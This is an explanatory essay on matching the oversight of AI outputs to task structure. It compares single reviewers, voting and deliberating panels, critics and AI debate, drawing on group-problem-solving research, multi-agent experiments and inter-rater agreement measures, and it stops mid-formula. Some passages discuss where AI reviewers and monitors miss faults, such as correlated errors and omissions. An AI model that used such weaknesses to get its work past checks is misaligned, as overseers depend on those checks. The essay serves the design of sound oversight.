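# One reviewer, a panel or several critics: matching the oversight of AI outputs to the structure of the task

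## What are the ways of checking AI work, and what makes a task well structured?

Oversight of AI outputs means examining what an AI system has produced before people rely on it or use it to train the system further. The examiner may be a person, another AI model, or a group of either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a widening gap between the supply of AI labour, which grows with computing power, and human oversight, which grows only within human limits. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) adds that the speed and complexity of AI computation make exhaustive inspection impossible. Anyone who organises checks therefore has to decide how many reviewers an output gets, and whether they vote, talk to one another or only report faults.

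A coding model may write a patch (a change to an existing program) that has to meet a written specification. An AI scribe, which drafts the medical note from a recorded consultation, may leave out something the patient said, and somebody then has to grade how serious the omission is. A chatbot may advise a user on a moral dilemma, and somebody has to rate the advice. A failing test can settle a dispute about the patch, but no such test exists for the advice. These tasks differ in structure, meaning the extent to which a right answer exists and someone who has it can show that it is right.

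### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a single reviewer, a person or model whose verdict decides whether people accept the output. It requires only one reading, and whatever the reviewer overlooks gets through. In the standard check on AI scribes, a single language model reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. The cost of such a check depends on how much work the reviewer does. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model call with a longer pipeline that checks each fact from the transcript separately. The single call cost about a tenth as much per note, or about a third as much when several notes shared the preparatory work on one consultation.

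On a voting panel, several reviewers judge the output separately and a fixed rule combines their verdicts or scores. Five reviewers cost about five times as much as one, and the extra spending adds little if all five make the same mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* similarly warns that when a model checks the work of another model with the same weaknesses, measured oversight looks steady while more errors get past it.

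Members of a deliberating panel discuss the output before giving a verdict, so one member can explain a fault the others missed. The panel takes up everyone's time at once, and its members no longer judge independently. They may also have goals other than finding the right answer. In the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), the researcher Meikle gives the example of a group member who cares more about pleasing the boss than being correct.

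Critics look for faults and report them, but leave the decision to somebody else. Fox and colleagues, for example, extracted lists of facts from medical consultations and used three model critics to audit them. With several critics, somebody has to remove duplicate reports, throw out the false ones and decide which of the rest matter, and this can take longer than the original search.

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The judge may be a person who could not have inspected all the work alone. The judge needs time to read both sets of arguments, and the answers must be definite enough to argue for. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer, whether it is right or wrong.

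Reviewers can give a verdict, a score or a list of faults. Panels vote on verdicts and average scores, while critics pool their lists. Suppose five reviewers read a patch and only one notices that it deletes a user's files under a rare condition. If they vote, the patch passes four to one. If they average their scores, the one low score reduces the result a little. If they pool their findings, whoever decides on the patch receives the report about the deleted files.

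The single model call that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and raised a false alarm on 6.2% of the sound ones. If three reviewers had these rates and their errors were independent, a panel that required two of them to agree would catch about 31% of the flawed notes, fewer than one reviewer alone, and falsely flag about 1% of the sound ones. A panel that counted any flag would catch about 75% and falsely flag about 17%. Real reviewers share errors, which would shrink both effects. Fox and colleagues found that voting among their judges shifted the balance between misses and false alarms but did not make detection good enough to use.

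Voting discards a finding that only one reviewer reports. This helps when most such findings are mistakes, but it hurts when the reviewer has noticed something real. If the other reviewers can confirm the finding after reading the report, the panel doesn't have to choose between accepting mistakes and losing real findings. Whether they can confirm it depends on the structure of the task.

### Where the idea of structure comes from

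The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, held that no formal definition of a well-structured problem is possible and offered six marks that such a problem has to a greater or lesser extent:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
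3. The solver can also represent the permitted moves from one state to another.
4. The same holds for any knowledge the solver may acquire about the problem along the way.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the representation matches the laws of nature accurately.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Checking a finished answer depends mostly on having a definite test that can be run in reasonable time. Formal logic has an excellent test, since a mechanical proof checker can verify any proposed proof of a theorem. Chess is less clear because a best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it in practice. Chess programs therefore maximise an approximate score and may still lose. Designing a house starts with no definite test.

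Simon concluded that there is "no real boundary" between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that structure depends partly on the power of the solver. One task can also contain both kinds. Designing a house is ill structured as a whole, but its small parts are well structured. The heating system, for example, has a clear requirement to meet, such as keeping the rooms at 70 degrees when the temperature outside falls to −5.

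Social psychologists came to a similar idea from the study of groups. They wanted to know when a group will adopt a right answer that one of its members already has. Levine and Smith, in *Group Cognition*, set out the four conditions that Laughlin and Ellis gave in 1986 for a demonstrably correct answer:

- The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for finding the answer.
- It has enough information to deduce the answer within that system.
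- At least one member knows the answer and has the ability and motivation to demonstrate it.
- The other members can recognise the right answer when they see it.

When a task clearly meets all four conditions, as algebra problems do, one correct member is enough to bring the group to the right answer, a pattern that Laughlin and Ellis called "truth wins". Experimenters have since run many group studies based on this distinction. Few tasks fully meet all four conditions, so Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a continuum, with algebra and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle near the top and mock jury verdicts and attitude judgments near the bottom. In a jury case, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, so one verdict may well be correct, but the evidence often doesn't let any juror prove it to the others.

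*Digital Facilitation of Group Work to Gain Predictable Performance* (Gimpel, Lahmer and colleagues, 2023) gives a more recent definition, which builds on Graf-Drasch and colleagues' 2022 analysis of earlier experiments. Under this definition, a well-defined task has one or more verifiably correct solutions and a guaranteed procedure for reaching them. An ill-defined task lacks a predetermined or verifiable solution, or lacks such a procedure.

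A task can have a verifiable answer without a guaranteed method for finding it, or the reverse. A proof in logic is easy to verify, but no known procedure guarantees finding one in a practical amount of time. Gimpel and colleagues also class numerical estimation as well defined, because a group can reach the number by successive guessing. But a member who guesses right may be unable to convince the rest, so the task would rank lower on Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. For oversight, a verifiable answer matters more than a guaranteed method, because the AI has already produced an answer.

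Gimpel and colleagues hold that an ill-defined task will remain ill-defined, but Simon thought that nearly all problems start out ill structured and gain structure as people prepare them for a solver. His treatment of chess suggests a way to reconcile the two views. Someone who replaces "find the best move" with "maximise this score" has a well-structured problem, but it is a different and narrower problem than winning at chess. A specification or a set of tests narrows a software problem in the same way. It gives reviewers a firm test, but that test may not match the original purpose.

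### Degrees and dimensions

Even a continuum from well structured to ill structured may be too simple. *The Task Space* describes 102 tasks from published group experiments along 24 dimensions, several of which come from Laughlin and Ellis. The dimensions include whether an expert could verify an acceptable solution, whether others would recognise a right answer once someone explained it, and whether there is only one best solution. A task can score high on one dimension and low on another. For example, a word puzzle with hundreds of valid answers has no single solution, but anyone with a dictionary can check each entry.

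The ratings came mostly from 121 online workers, and the researchers averaged them into values between 0 and 1. Most of the questions allowed only yes or no, so for these 0.5 means that half the raters said yes. Raters may split this way because the task partly has the feature, or because they read the question differently. All the tasks came from laboratories, where goals tend to be much clearer than in ordinary work.

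Information theory offers another way to express degrees of structure. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for any task in which a model produces an output *Y* from an input *X*:

R = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty which the input removes. If the input settles the output completely, R equals 1. Otherwise a gap remains, which Majumdar splits in two:

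1 − R = δr + δu

The term δr stands for uncertainty that more information, such as a missing document or another medical test, would remove. The term δu stands for uncertainty that no information would remove, because the right output depends on taste or values with no fixed answer. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable when both terms are zero, ideally verifiable when only δr is above zero, and unverifiable when δu is above zero.

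The theory concerns models that produce answers, but the same distinction applies to the people who check those answers. Two reviewers may disagree because neither has seen the full specification, in which case the simplest remedy is to show it to them. If they disagree because they value different things, more documents will not resolve the disagreement, and adding reviewers will only show how opinion is divided.

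### Difficulty, complexity, stakes and skill

A task can be hard but well structured, like proving a difficult theorem, or easy but ill structured, like choosing a colour for a front door. People often call a task ill structured when they mean that it is hard.

Complexity is also separate from how checkable a task is. In its own experiment, *The Task Space* built each of 20 tasks at three levels of complexity, for instance by adding students, rooms and constraints to a room-assignment problem. A valid assignment is just as checkable in the large version as in the small one, though the check takes longer. Complexity also depends on who does the task. *Individual versus collaborative problem solving* gave one demonstrable mathematics problem to 110 seventh-grade pupils. It was complex for the 69 in ordinary classes but not for the 41 in accelerated ones.

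A task's stakes depend on what happens if the answer is wrong. Higher stakes do not make the right answer less definite. A patch for a video game and a patch for an infusion pump can have equally precise specifications, though the pump patch deserves more careful checking.

The skill of the reviewer is the hardest of these to separate, because Laughlin and Ellis built it into their conditions for demonstrability. A proof that is plain to a mathematician demonstrates nothing to someone who cannot read it. *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams* argues that the usual concept of demonstrability suits real teams poorly, since their members differ in expertise and their tasks have many facets. It also reports that groups decide better when their members are more able to raise demonstrability, by showing that their own proposals are right and recognising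 when other people's are. So whether a right answer exists depends on the task, while demonstrability also depends on the people or models who review it and can change when a reviewer is replaced.

### Producing an answer and checking one

Most experiments on groups measure how well people produce answers, but oversight starts once an answer exists. Checking an answer can take much less or much more effort than producing it. Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test.

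The gap between the effort of finding an answer and the effort of checking it can be measured in web research. BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online but must satisfy stated conditions. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls, such as web searches, to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one. Preparation can widen the gap. Wei points out that reading code for errors is tedious, but running it against good tests is quick once somebody has written them.

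Research by AI agents is often hard on both counts. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that anyone checking a long piece of such research has to rebuild the reasoning behind it, and that a checker who skips levels can miss errors that compound. People who do the research themselves work through that reasoning anyway. A tired reader is likely to approve a plausible report after only a brief look.

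A checker may also have to search for what is missing. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, the results ran from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing, where chance would give 0.5. The difficulty is in thinking to look for the missing fact, because once somebody names it, a reader can check the transcript and the note to see whether it was left out.

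This limits how far studies of group problem solving apply to oversight. Laughlin and Ellis's requirement that other group members recognise a right answer transfers well because it concerns checking. Evidence that a group is good at thinking up answers is less relevant, since a reviewer may never need to think one up.

### Placing the three examples

The code patch lies near the well-structured end. Majumdar counts code with a complete specification as fully verifiable, provided that any program with the required behaviour counts as correct, however it is written. If the specification is ambiguous, the task becomes ideally verifiable, and asking the specification's author may resolve the ambiguity. Checking that a patch passes its tests is quick, but showing that it contains no vulnerability can require a full audit or a formal proof. However, a critic who finds a vulnerability can usually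 demonstrate it by making the program fail.

Judging the severity of a clinical omission falls between well-structured and poorly structured tasks. A reviewer can check the transcript to see whether the note omits a fact, but how much the omission matters is a clinical judgment, which Fox and colleagues recorded as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two advanced models that graded the same details without written guidance agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a rubric, two models from different families reached 0.662. The rubric was not the only difference, since the unguided models came from a single family and graded fewer items.

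Doctors' grades were close to the models' but sometimes differed by one grade. In the companion study, *One note in three* (2026), a physician graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades. The physician agreed exactly on 14 and differed by one grade on the other six, but graded only three of the models' seven critical facts as critical. This physician had also written the rubric, which may have raised the agreement. A clinician outside the research later used the rubric on a different sample and matched 9 of 12 grades, with the other three one grade away. Such reviewers can rule out many grades as wrong and still disagree about the exact grade.

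Advice on a moral dilemma is near the ill-structured end. Gimpel and colleagues use moral reasoning as their example of an ill-defined task that needs much coordination, and Majumdar lists open-ended advice among the unverifiable tasks. SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* describes the proper response to such a problem as a claim justified by an argument. Reviewers can still check parts of the advice firmly. If a user asks whether to report a relative's fraud, they can establish whether the chatbot misstated the law or ignored something the user had said. But two careful reviewers can weigh loyalty against honesty differently, and so give different marks, without either being mistaken.

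## On which tasks do groups beat their best member?

A group can do better than its average member and still do worse than its best one. Researchers call it weak group advantage when a group beats its average member working alone, and strong group advantage when it beats its best member working alone. Weak advantage is a reason to prefer a panel to a reviewer picked at random. If a known expert is available, the panel is the more accurate choice only if it has strong advantage.

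Experimenters measure both by comparing a real group with a nominal group, which is a set of people who worked alone and are treated as a group only on paper. The two groups are the same size, so any difference between them comes from the interaction.

### From members' answers to a group's answer

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, gave a simple model of a group at work. Suppose each of *n* people has a probability *p* of solving a problem alone, and the group succeeds whenever at least one of them can solve it. The group's chance of success is then

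P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where (1 − p)^n is the chance that everyone fails. This is "truth wins" as a formula. It assumes that members succeed or fail independently and that a member who has the answer always gets it accepted.

Other rules require more agreement. Under "truth-supported wins", the group adopts the right answer only if at least two members have it, so that one can back up the other. Under the majority rule, more than half the members must have it. If each member has a 40% chance of being right alone, the three rules give these chances of a right group answer:

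| Rule | Correct members needed | Group of three | Group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | one | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Truth-supported wins | two | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Majority | more than half | 0.35 | 0.32 |

In a group of three, two members are a majority, so truth-supported wins and majority give the same result. Expanding the group to five nearly doubles the chance of success under truth-supported wins, which needs only two correct members, but slightly lowers it under majority, which needs three. A five-person majority does worse than one person alone because most of its members are usually wrong. If each member were right 60% of the time, a majority of five would be right 68% of the time.

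A truth-wins group does as well as its best member but never better, because it fails whenever all its members would have failed alone. But this comparison is with the member who turns out to be best on the task, which nobody can know beforehand if the members are equally skilled. If five people each have an independent 40% chance of solving a problem, a manager who picks one of them has a 40% chance of success, while a truth-wins group of all five has a 92% chance. Whether a group beats its best member can therefore depend on whether researchers identify that member by the result on the task itself or by earlier performance. Earlier performance is the more realistic standard for oversight, because an organisation has to choose its reviewer before the review.

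A group can beat even the member who does best on that occasion only by combining partial work. Lorge and Solomon built their second model on this idea, using results that the psychologist Shaw had published about twenty years earlier. Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In the first puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a small boat. Three of the 21 individuals solved it, so the truth-wins model predicts that 46% of groups would succeed, and three of the five did. No individual solved the second puzzle, about missionaries and cannibals, but three of the five groups did, which the truth-wins model can hardly explain.

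In Shaw's experiment, 13 of the 21 individuals went wrong on the first move of the husbands puzzle, but none of the five groups did. Lorge and Solomon therefore modelled a puzzle as two stages that different members might solve. Suppose 15% of people can solve both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. Then 48% of four-person groups include someone who can solve the whole puzzle, but in 61% the members can solve both stages between them. Because Lorge and Solomon chose these shares to match Shaw's results, which came from only five groups, the model shows only one way strong advantage could have arisen.

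Both models describe what a group could achieve if it used its members' abilities fully. Real groups often fall short of that potential because of what they lose by working together, which the psychologist Ivan Steiner called "process losses" in 1972. Members may put in less effort because others are there, spend time on coordination, or talk a colleague out of a correct answer.

### Which rule fits which task

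Patrick Laughlin, who set out the conditions for a demonstrable answer with Ellis, tested these rules in a long series of experiments. Participants usually answer alone first and then in groups, so that researchers can see how many correct members a group needs before it gives the right answer.

Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976), in *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, gave two tests to 501 female high school students. The Remote Associates Test asks for a word that links three others, such as "cheese" for *cottage*, *Swiss* and *cake*. Truth wins best described the groups' answers on this test. On the Otis test of general mental ability, the same groups followed a truth-supported pattern when three or four members knew the answer, and gained something from working together when two or none did. A member who was right alone faced strong pressure to conform. Because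 the groups were the same on both tests, the difference must come from the tasks. A likely reason is that anyone who hears "cheese" can see at once that it fits, whereas many items on a general ability test need an explanation.

Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, summarise Laughlin's conclusion that the more demonstrable the answer, the fewer correct members a group needs. One correct member is enough for a typical problem in mathematics or logic, while about two thirds of the members have to agree on matters of taste or value.

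The truth-wins process alone would only bring a group up to the level of its best member, but some of Laughlin's groups did better. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) reports experiments in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order, and people had to work out the code. On each trial they proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. For example, if the answer to A + B is DG, then D must stand for 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17.

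Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals, and they proposed more complex sums. Groups of two needed more trials than the larger groups, but adding a fourth or fifth member made no difference. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat the best individuals on arithmetic puzzles written in letters. These puzzles suit groups unusually well because one member can contribute a single deduction, the others can verify it, and the next person can build on it.

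Groups gain less on other well-structured tasks. One is *induction*, which means inferring a general rule from examples. In the second experiment of *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups matched the best individuals but did not surpass them. In the first, groups often settled disagreements by proposing a hypothesis that was new to the discussion, and very few of these were correct. A group that disagrees can therefore settle on a compromise that is worse than an answer one of its members already had.

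Most of these experiments compare what members knew beforehand with what the group answered. In *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out that few studies had observed the conversation, so it was unclear to what extent correct members demonstrate their solutions. A group that follows its most confident member would produce the same pattern as "truth wins" if confident members tend to be right.

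### What complexity changes

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) tested whether groups gain more on complex problems, using a task whose complexity could be changed while everything else stayed the same. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student had a stated value for each room, and the aim was to get the highest total value while respecting constraints, for example that two particular students must not share a room or live next door to each other. A simple version had six students, four rooms and two constraints, while a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. The researchers ranked the versions by complexity, measured by how long a computer program took to find the best assignment.

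In the first phase, 1,200 people solved five problems alone. Of these, 828 went on to a second phase with five new problems, ranging from very low to very high complexity. In that phase, 237 people worked alone and the rest worked in groups of three. Group members could chat by text and move different students at the same time. The researchers picked the best member of each nominal group from first-phase results, as a manager would have to.

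Groups scored higher than a randomly chosen individual, but slightly lower than the individual with the best earlier score. On the most complex problems, groups finished as quickly as the fastest individuals and were more efficient, measured as score divided by time, than every selected individual. On the simplest problems, they were considerably less efficient than the selected individuals.

Nearly all scores were above 80% of the maximum, while average times ranged from two to six minutes, so efficiency in this experiment mostly reflects speed. Speed here means elapsed time, so three people who finish in four minutes count as taking four minutes, even though they used twelve minutes of labour. A group may therefore suit an urgent problem even when one good person would use less labour.

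Time stamps on every move let the researchers see where groups gained and lost time. Groups reached a first solution sooner than individuals, and on complex problems they also reached their best solution sooner. They then lost time because they kept exploring after finding their best solution and took longer to agree to submit. These losses were about the same at every level of complexity, but the gains grew with complexity, so groups were slower than individuals on simple problems and faster on complex ones.

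The groups also tried more solutions, and more varied ones, than individuals did, but their best solution was no better than that of the highest-scoring individuals. Groups submitted something worse than their own best solution about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals.

A smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle had the opposite result. In *Better together* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), 85 people, mostly students, worked alone or in threes over video. On simple problems, groups scored 100% of the maximum and individuals 94%. On complex problems, groups scored 90% and individuals 94%, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

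This result is much weaker evidence because there were only seven groups at each level of complexity, and the analysis counted their members as separate cases although each group gave one shared answer. The complex version also had only eight students to place. The way people worked may matter more, since a group that cannot work in parallel loses much of its advantage in speed. In the video groups, one person shared a screen for everyone, whereas Almaatouq and colleagues let all members move students at once.

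### Twenty tasks in one experiment

A single puzzle provides limited evidence about tasks in general. *The Task Space* reports an experiment in which 1,231 people worked alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. The tasks included anagrams, typing, room assignment, writing advertisements and moral reasoning. This gave 180 combinations of task, complexity and group size, of which 120 involved groups.

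Groups beat a randomly chosen member of a nominal group in 93% of those 120 conditions, but they beat the best member in only 26%. They had weak advantage on 19 of the 20 tasks and strong advantage on five. Group performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. This variation could explain much of the apparent conflict in older research, since most experiments on groups used a single task. Someone who had studied only typing would have concluded that groups beat the average person but not the best one, while someone studying only word construction would have found that they beat both.

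The researchers then trained a statistical model on 15 of the tasks and used it to predict group advantage on the other five. To see which features the model depended on, they shuffled the ratings for one feature at a time and measured how much the predictions got worse. Demonstrable correctness, which combined seven of the rated dimensions, mattered most for both weak and strong advantage. Groups had a greater advantage when an answer could more easily be shown to be correct. Creativity was the next most important feature, and groups also gained when they could divide a task into separate parts. Uncertainty about whether a solution would work predicted a smaller advantage.

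Group advantage was among the highest on anagrams and among the lowest on moral reasoning. Two creative tasks show the role of demonstrability more clearly. Groups had a strong advantage in word construction, where people make as many words as they can from given letters, but not in writing an appealing advertisement. Words are easy to check, so members could add to one another's lists. Groups that wrote advertisements got caught up in discussing whether a draft was appealing.

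The researchers compared different tasks instead of varying how demonstrable a given task was, and tested the predictions on only five of them. Because the tasks also differ in other ways, the finding is a correlation, though it fits what Laughlin found with other tasks and methods. Complexity had no such consistent effect. Group advantage grew with complexity in room assignment but shrank with it in Whac-a-Mole, a game of fast reactions.

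The result for moral reasoning also depends on how researchers score a task that has no agreed answer. The version Gimpel and colleagues describe scores how rigorously a group evaluates arguments about two dilemmas, not which conclusion it reaches. A group could score badly and still give advice that many people would find sensible.

Even when a group has a strong advantage, bringing people together is not always worthwhile. On one task, listing ways to sort food into categories, groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But three people working separately could produce up to three times as many ideas as the best individual, counting duplicates. Older research on brainstorming uses this tougher comparison and finds that groups that talk produce fewer ideas than the same people working apart. For an organisation that wants a long list of ideas or faults, pooling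 separate work is the relevant alternative.

### Consistent groups are not always better groups

*The Task Space* cites Graf-Drasch and colleagues (2022), who compared 21 experiments on collective intelligence, as support for its findings. Researchers have used this term since 2010 for a group's general ability to do well across many kinds of task. They test for it much as psychologists test for general intelligence in individuals, by checking whether groups that do well on one task also do well on others. Graf-Drasch and colleagues found this general ability across well-structured tasks but not across ill-structured ones, where performance seemed to depend on several separate factors.

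This finding is about how consistently groups perform, and it doesn't show that groups beat individuals. If one group came first on five puzzles and another came last on all five, both would be perfectly consistent, but the best member of each group might still have done better alone on every puzzle.

Consistency is still useful to anyone who appoints a panel, because a panel's record on well-structured reviews should give some indication of how it will do on the next one. A good record on one ill-structured task, such as rating advice, is weak evidence of how the panel will do on another.

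Structure may not be the whole explanation. Gimpel and colleagues note that the studies that found collective intelligence mostly used well-defined tasks that members could do largely on their own. Ill-defined tasks usually need more coordination, so it is hard to tell whether the lack of structure or the need for coordination makes performance unpredictable. Few studies had looked at well-defined tasks that require much coordination. Gimpel and colleagues tested such tasks with 64 online groups and used a chatbot to guide the discussion. With the chatbot's guidance, the average intelligence of a group's members became related to the group's performance.

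### Teams of AI agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a comparable test with AI agents, meaning language models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as web search. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them.
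- In a centralised team, one agent directs the others and checks their work.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages with one another.
- A hybrid team has a directing agent and also lets the other agents talk among themselves.

Teams and single agents had the same total allowance of steps. Across 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, the average effect of using a team was close to zero, but the effect varied enormously between tasks:

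| Task | Change in success rate compared with one agent, from worst to best team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software issues | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, success rose from 35% for a single agent to 63% for a centralised team. In planning, it fell from 57% for a single agent to 35% for the best team design and 17% for the worst.

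The records of the agents' work suggest why. To analyse a company, one agent can read the regulatory news, another can search official filings and a third can assess the effect on operations, before the directing agent combines their findings. A single agent can make a wall in Minecraft in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the recipe took only an instant to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its allowance on messages about this work.

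The difference between financial analysis and planning depends on whether the agents can work on different parts of the task at the same time. Complexity does not explain it, since Kim and colleagues gave the two tasks almost the same complexity score, 0.41 and 0.42. Structure in Laughlin's sense does not explain it either, because the planning task has a definite goal and anyone can see whether the agent has built the wall. A demonstrable answer helps a group recognise success but not divide the work.

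Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of attempts. This may explain the small losses in software repair, where most models were already above that level. The evidence for software is limited because each combination was tested on only 20 problems. The models date from 2025, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the pattern holds for newer models, which succeed more often alone, teams will add less on the same tasks.

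### What carries over to checking

Nearly all these groups had to produce an answer, but the truth-wins formula also applies to a review panel if the solution is replaced by a fault in the output, with *p* as the chance that one reviewer notices it. Suppose five reviewers each have a 40% chance of noticing the fault. The panel will catch it 92% of the time if anyone who notices it can prove it to the rest, but only 32% of the time if a majority must notice it themselves. A reviewer can prove that a patch is faulty by making it crash, but has no comparable way to prove that moral advice is wrong.

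Massolo and Traversi's own experiments come closer to checking, because people judged arguments they had not written. In the first, 115 psychology students in Argentina decided, alone and then in groups of four or five, whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed logically. The average share of correct answers rose from 71% to 78%, though practice may explain part of the rise, since everyone judged the same arguments twice.

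"Truth wins", the rule that a group gets the answer right if at least one member does, fitted 79% of the group verdicts, more than any other rule. But "truth-supported wins", which requires at least two correct members, fitted 77%, so the data barely separate the two. When only one member had been right beforehand, the group gave the right verdict 27% of the time, even though validity in logic is a textbook example of a demonstrable answer.

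Discussion helped people accept valid arguments but did not help them reject invalid ones. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, the share of correct judgments rose from 63% to 88%. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, the share went from 51% to 44%, a change that could be due to chance. This is worrying for oversight, because reviewers of AI work have to catch hidden flaws in arguments for plausible conclusions.

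The second experiment, which used arguments about abortion, had different results. Groups became better at rejecting invalid arguments for conclusions they agreed with and worse at rejecting invalid arguments for conclusions they opposed. Massolo and Traversi conclude that a "majority" rule described these groups better than a "truth wins" rule. However, a lone correct member prevailed in 7 of 17 cases, a higher rate than in the first experiment. Because 92% of the participants were on the same side of the issue, the experiment cannot show how a divided panel would behave.

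Kim and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that a central checker helps AI teams, though it is weaker than their larger figures suggest. From the agents' records, they estimate that errors multiplied about 17-fold in independent teams but only about fourfold in centralised ones, where the directing agent checks the others' work before combining it. However, the teams' failure rate across tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, and the multiplication of errors did not predict success once the researchers allowed for other features of the teams.

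Checking work may be easier to divide than doing it. The planning agents could not carry out a later step until an earlier one had changed the state of the game. A finished plan or written proof already lists every step, so one reviewer can check whether step seven follows from step six while another checks step two. None of these experiments tested such a division, and reviewers who each read one part could miss a contradiction between parts.

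A review panel is also likely to have process losses. The groups that Almaatouq and colleagues studied took extra time to reach agreement on simple problems as well as complex ones, and a panel discussing a two-line patch would probably do the same for little benefit. The groups also sometimes found a good solution and then submitted a worse one. A panel might likewise hear about a real fault and still approve the output. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest storing a group's best solutions so that members can return to them. A review panel could keep a written list of reported faults and answer each one before giving a verdict.

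## How many raters does a judgment need when raters disagree?

When nobody can prove a verdict correct, as with advice on a moral dilemma, the result depends on who sits on the panel. Inter-rater reliability measures how consistently different raters score the same items. An organiser can use it to estimate how many raters a panel needs so that changing its members would make little difference to the result.

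Few researchers calculate how many raters they need. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 recent papers in which people evaluated long texts by AI models. Among the papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three. Only about half of those with more than one rater reported how well the raters agreed. None used a power analysis, the standard way to choose a sample size in advance.

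### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same verdict. But raters who guess will also agree some of the time, and Cohen's kappa allows for that. Suppose reviewers A and B mark 100 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
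| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers. Each accepts 80% of the answers, so if they gave verdicts at random at that rate, both would accept 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance would therefore produce 68% agreement. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement on chance that the reviewers achieve:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If both had accepted half the answers and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. So kappa tends to be low when one verdict is much more common than the other, which is normal when people check a system that usually works. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, list this among several criticisms of such measures, along with doubts about whether correcting for chance makes sense. Kappa is safest to read beside the raw percentage. For example, Mei and colleagues' own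 raters agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions about the papers, with a kappa of 0.51.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is what would result from shuffling all the ratings among the items. For the table above, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which a three-point gap should count for more than a one-point gap. Alpha values are interpreted like kappa values, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than they would by chance.

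The intraclass correlation, which suits numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or their one-off errors. One version measures absolute agreement and another measures only consistency. If one reviewer always scores a point higher than another, the two are perfectly consistent but do not agree. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports this pattern among four AI judges of mental-health answers. On empathy and helpfulness, their consistency ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, but their absolute agreement ranged only from 0.29 to 0.74. Such judges could rank outputs reliably, but if an output needed a score of at least four to be accepted, the verdict would depend on which judge scored it.

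### How far averaging helps

Let T be the variance between items and E the variance that one rater's errors add. The reliability of a single rater is

R = T / (T + E)

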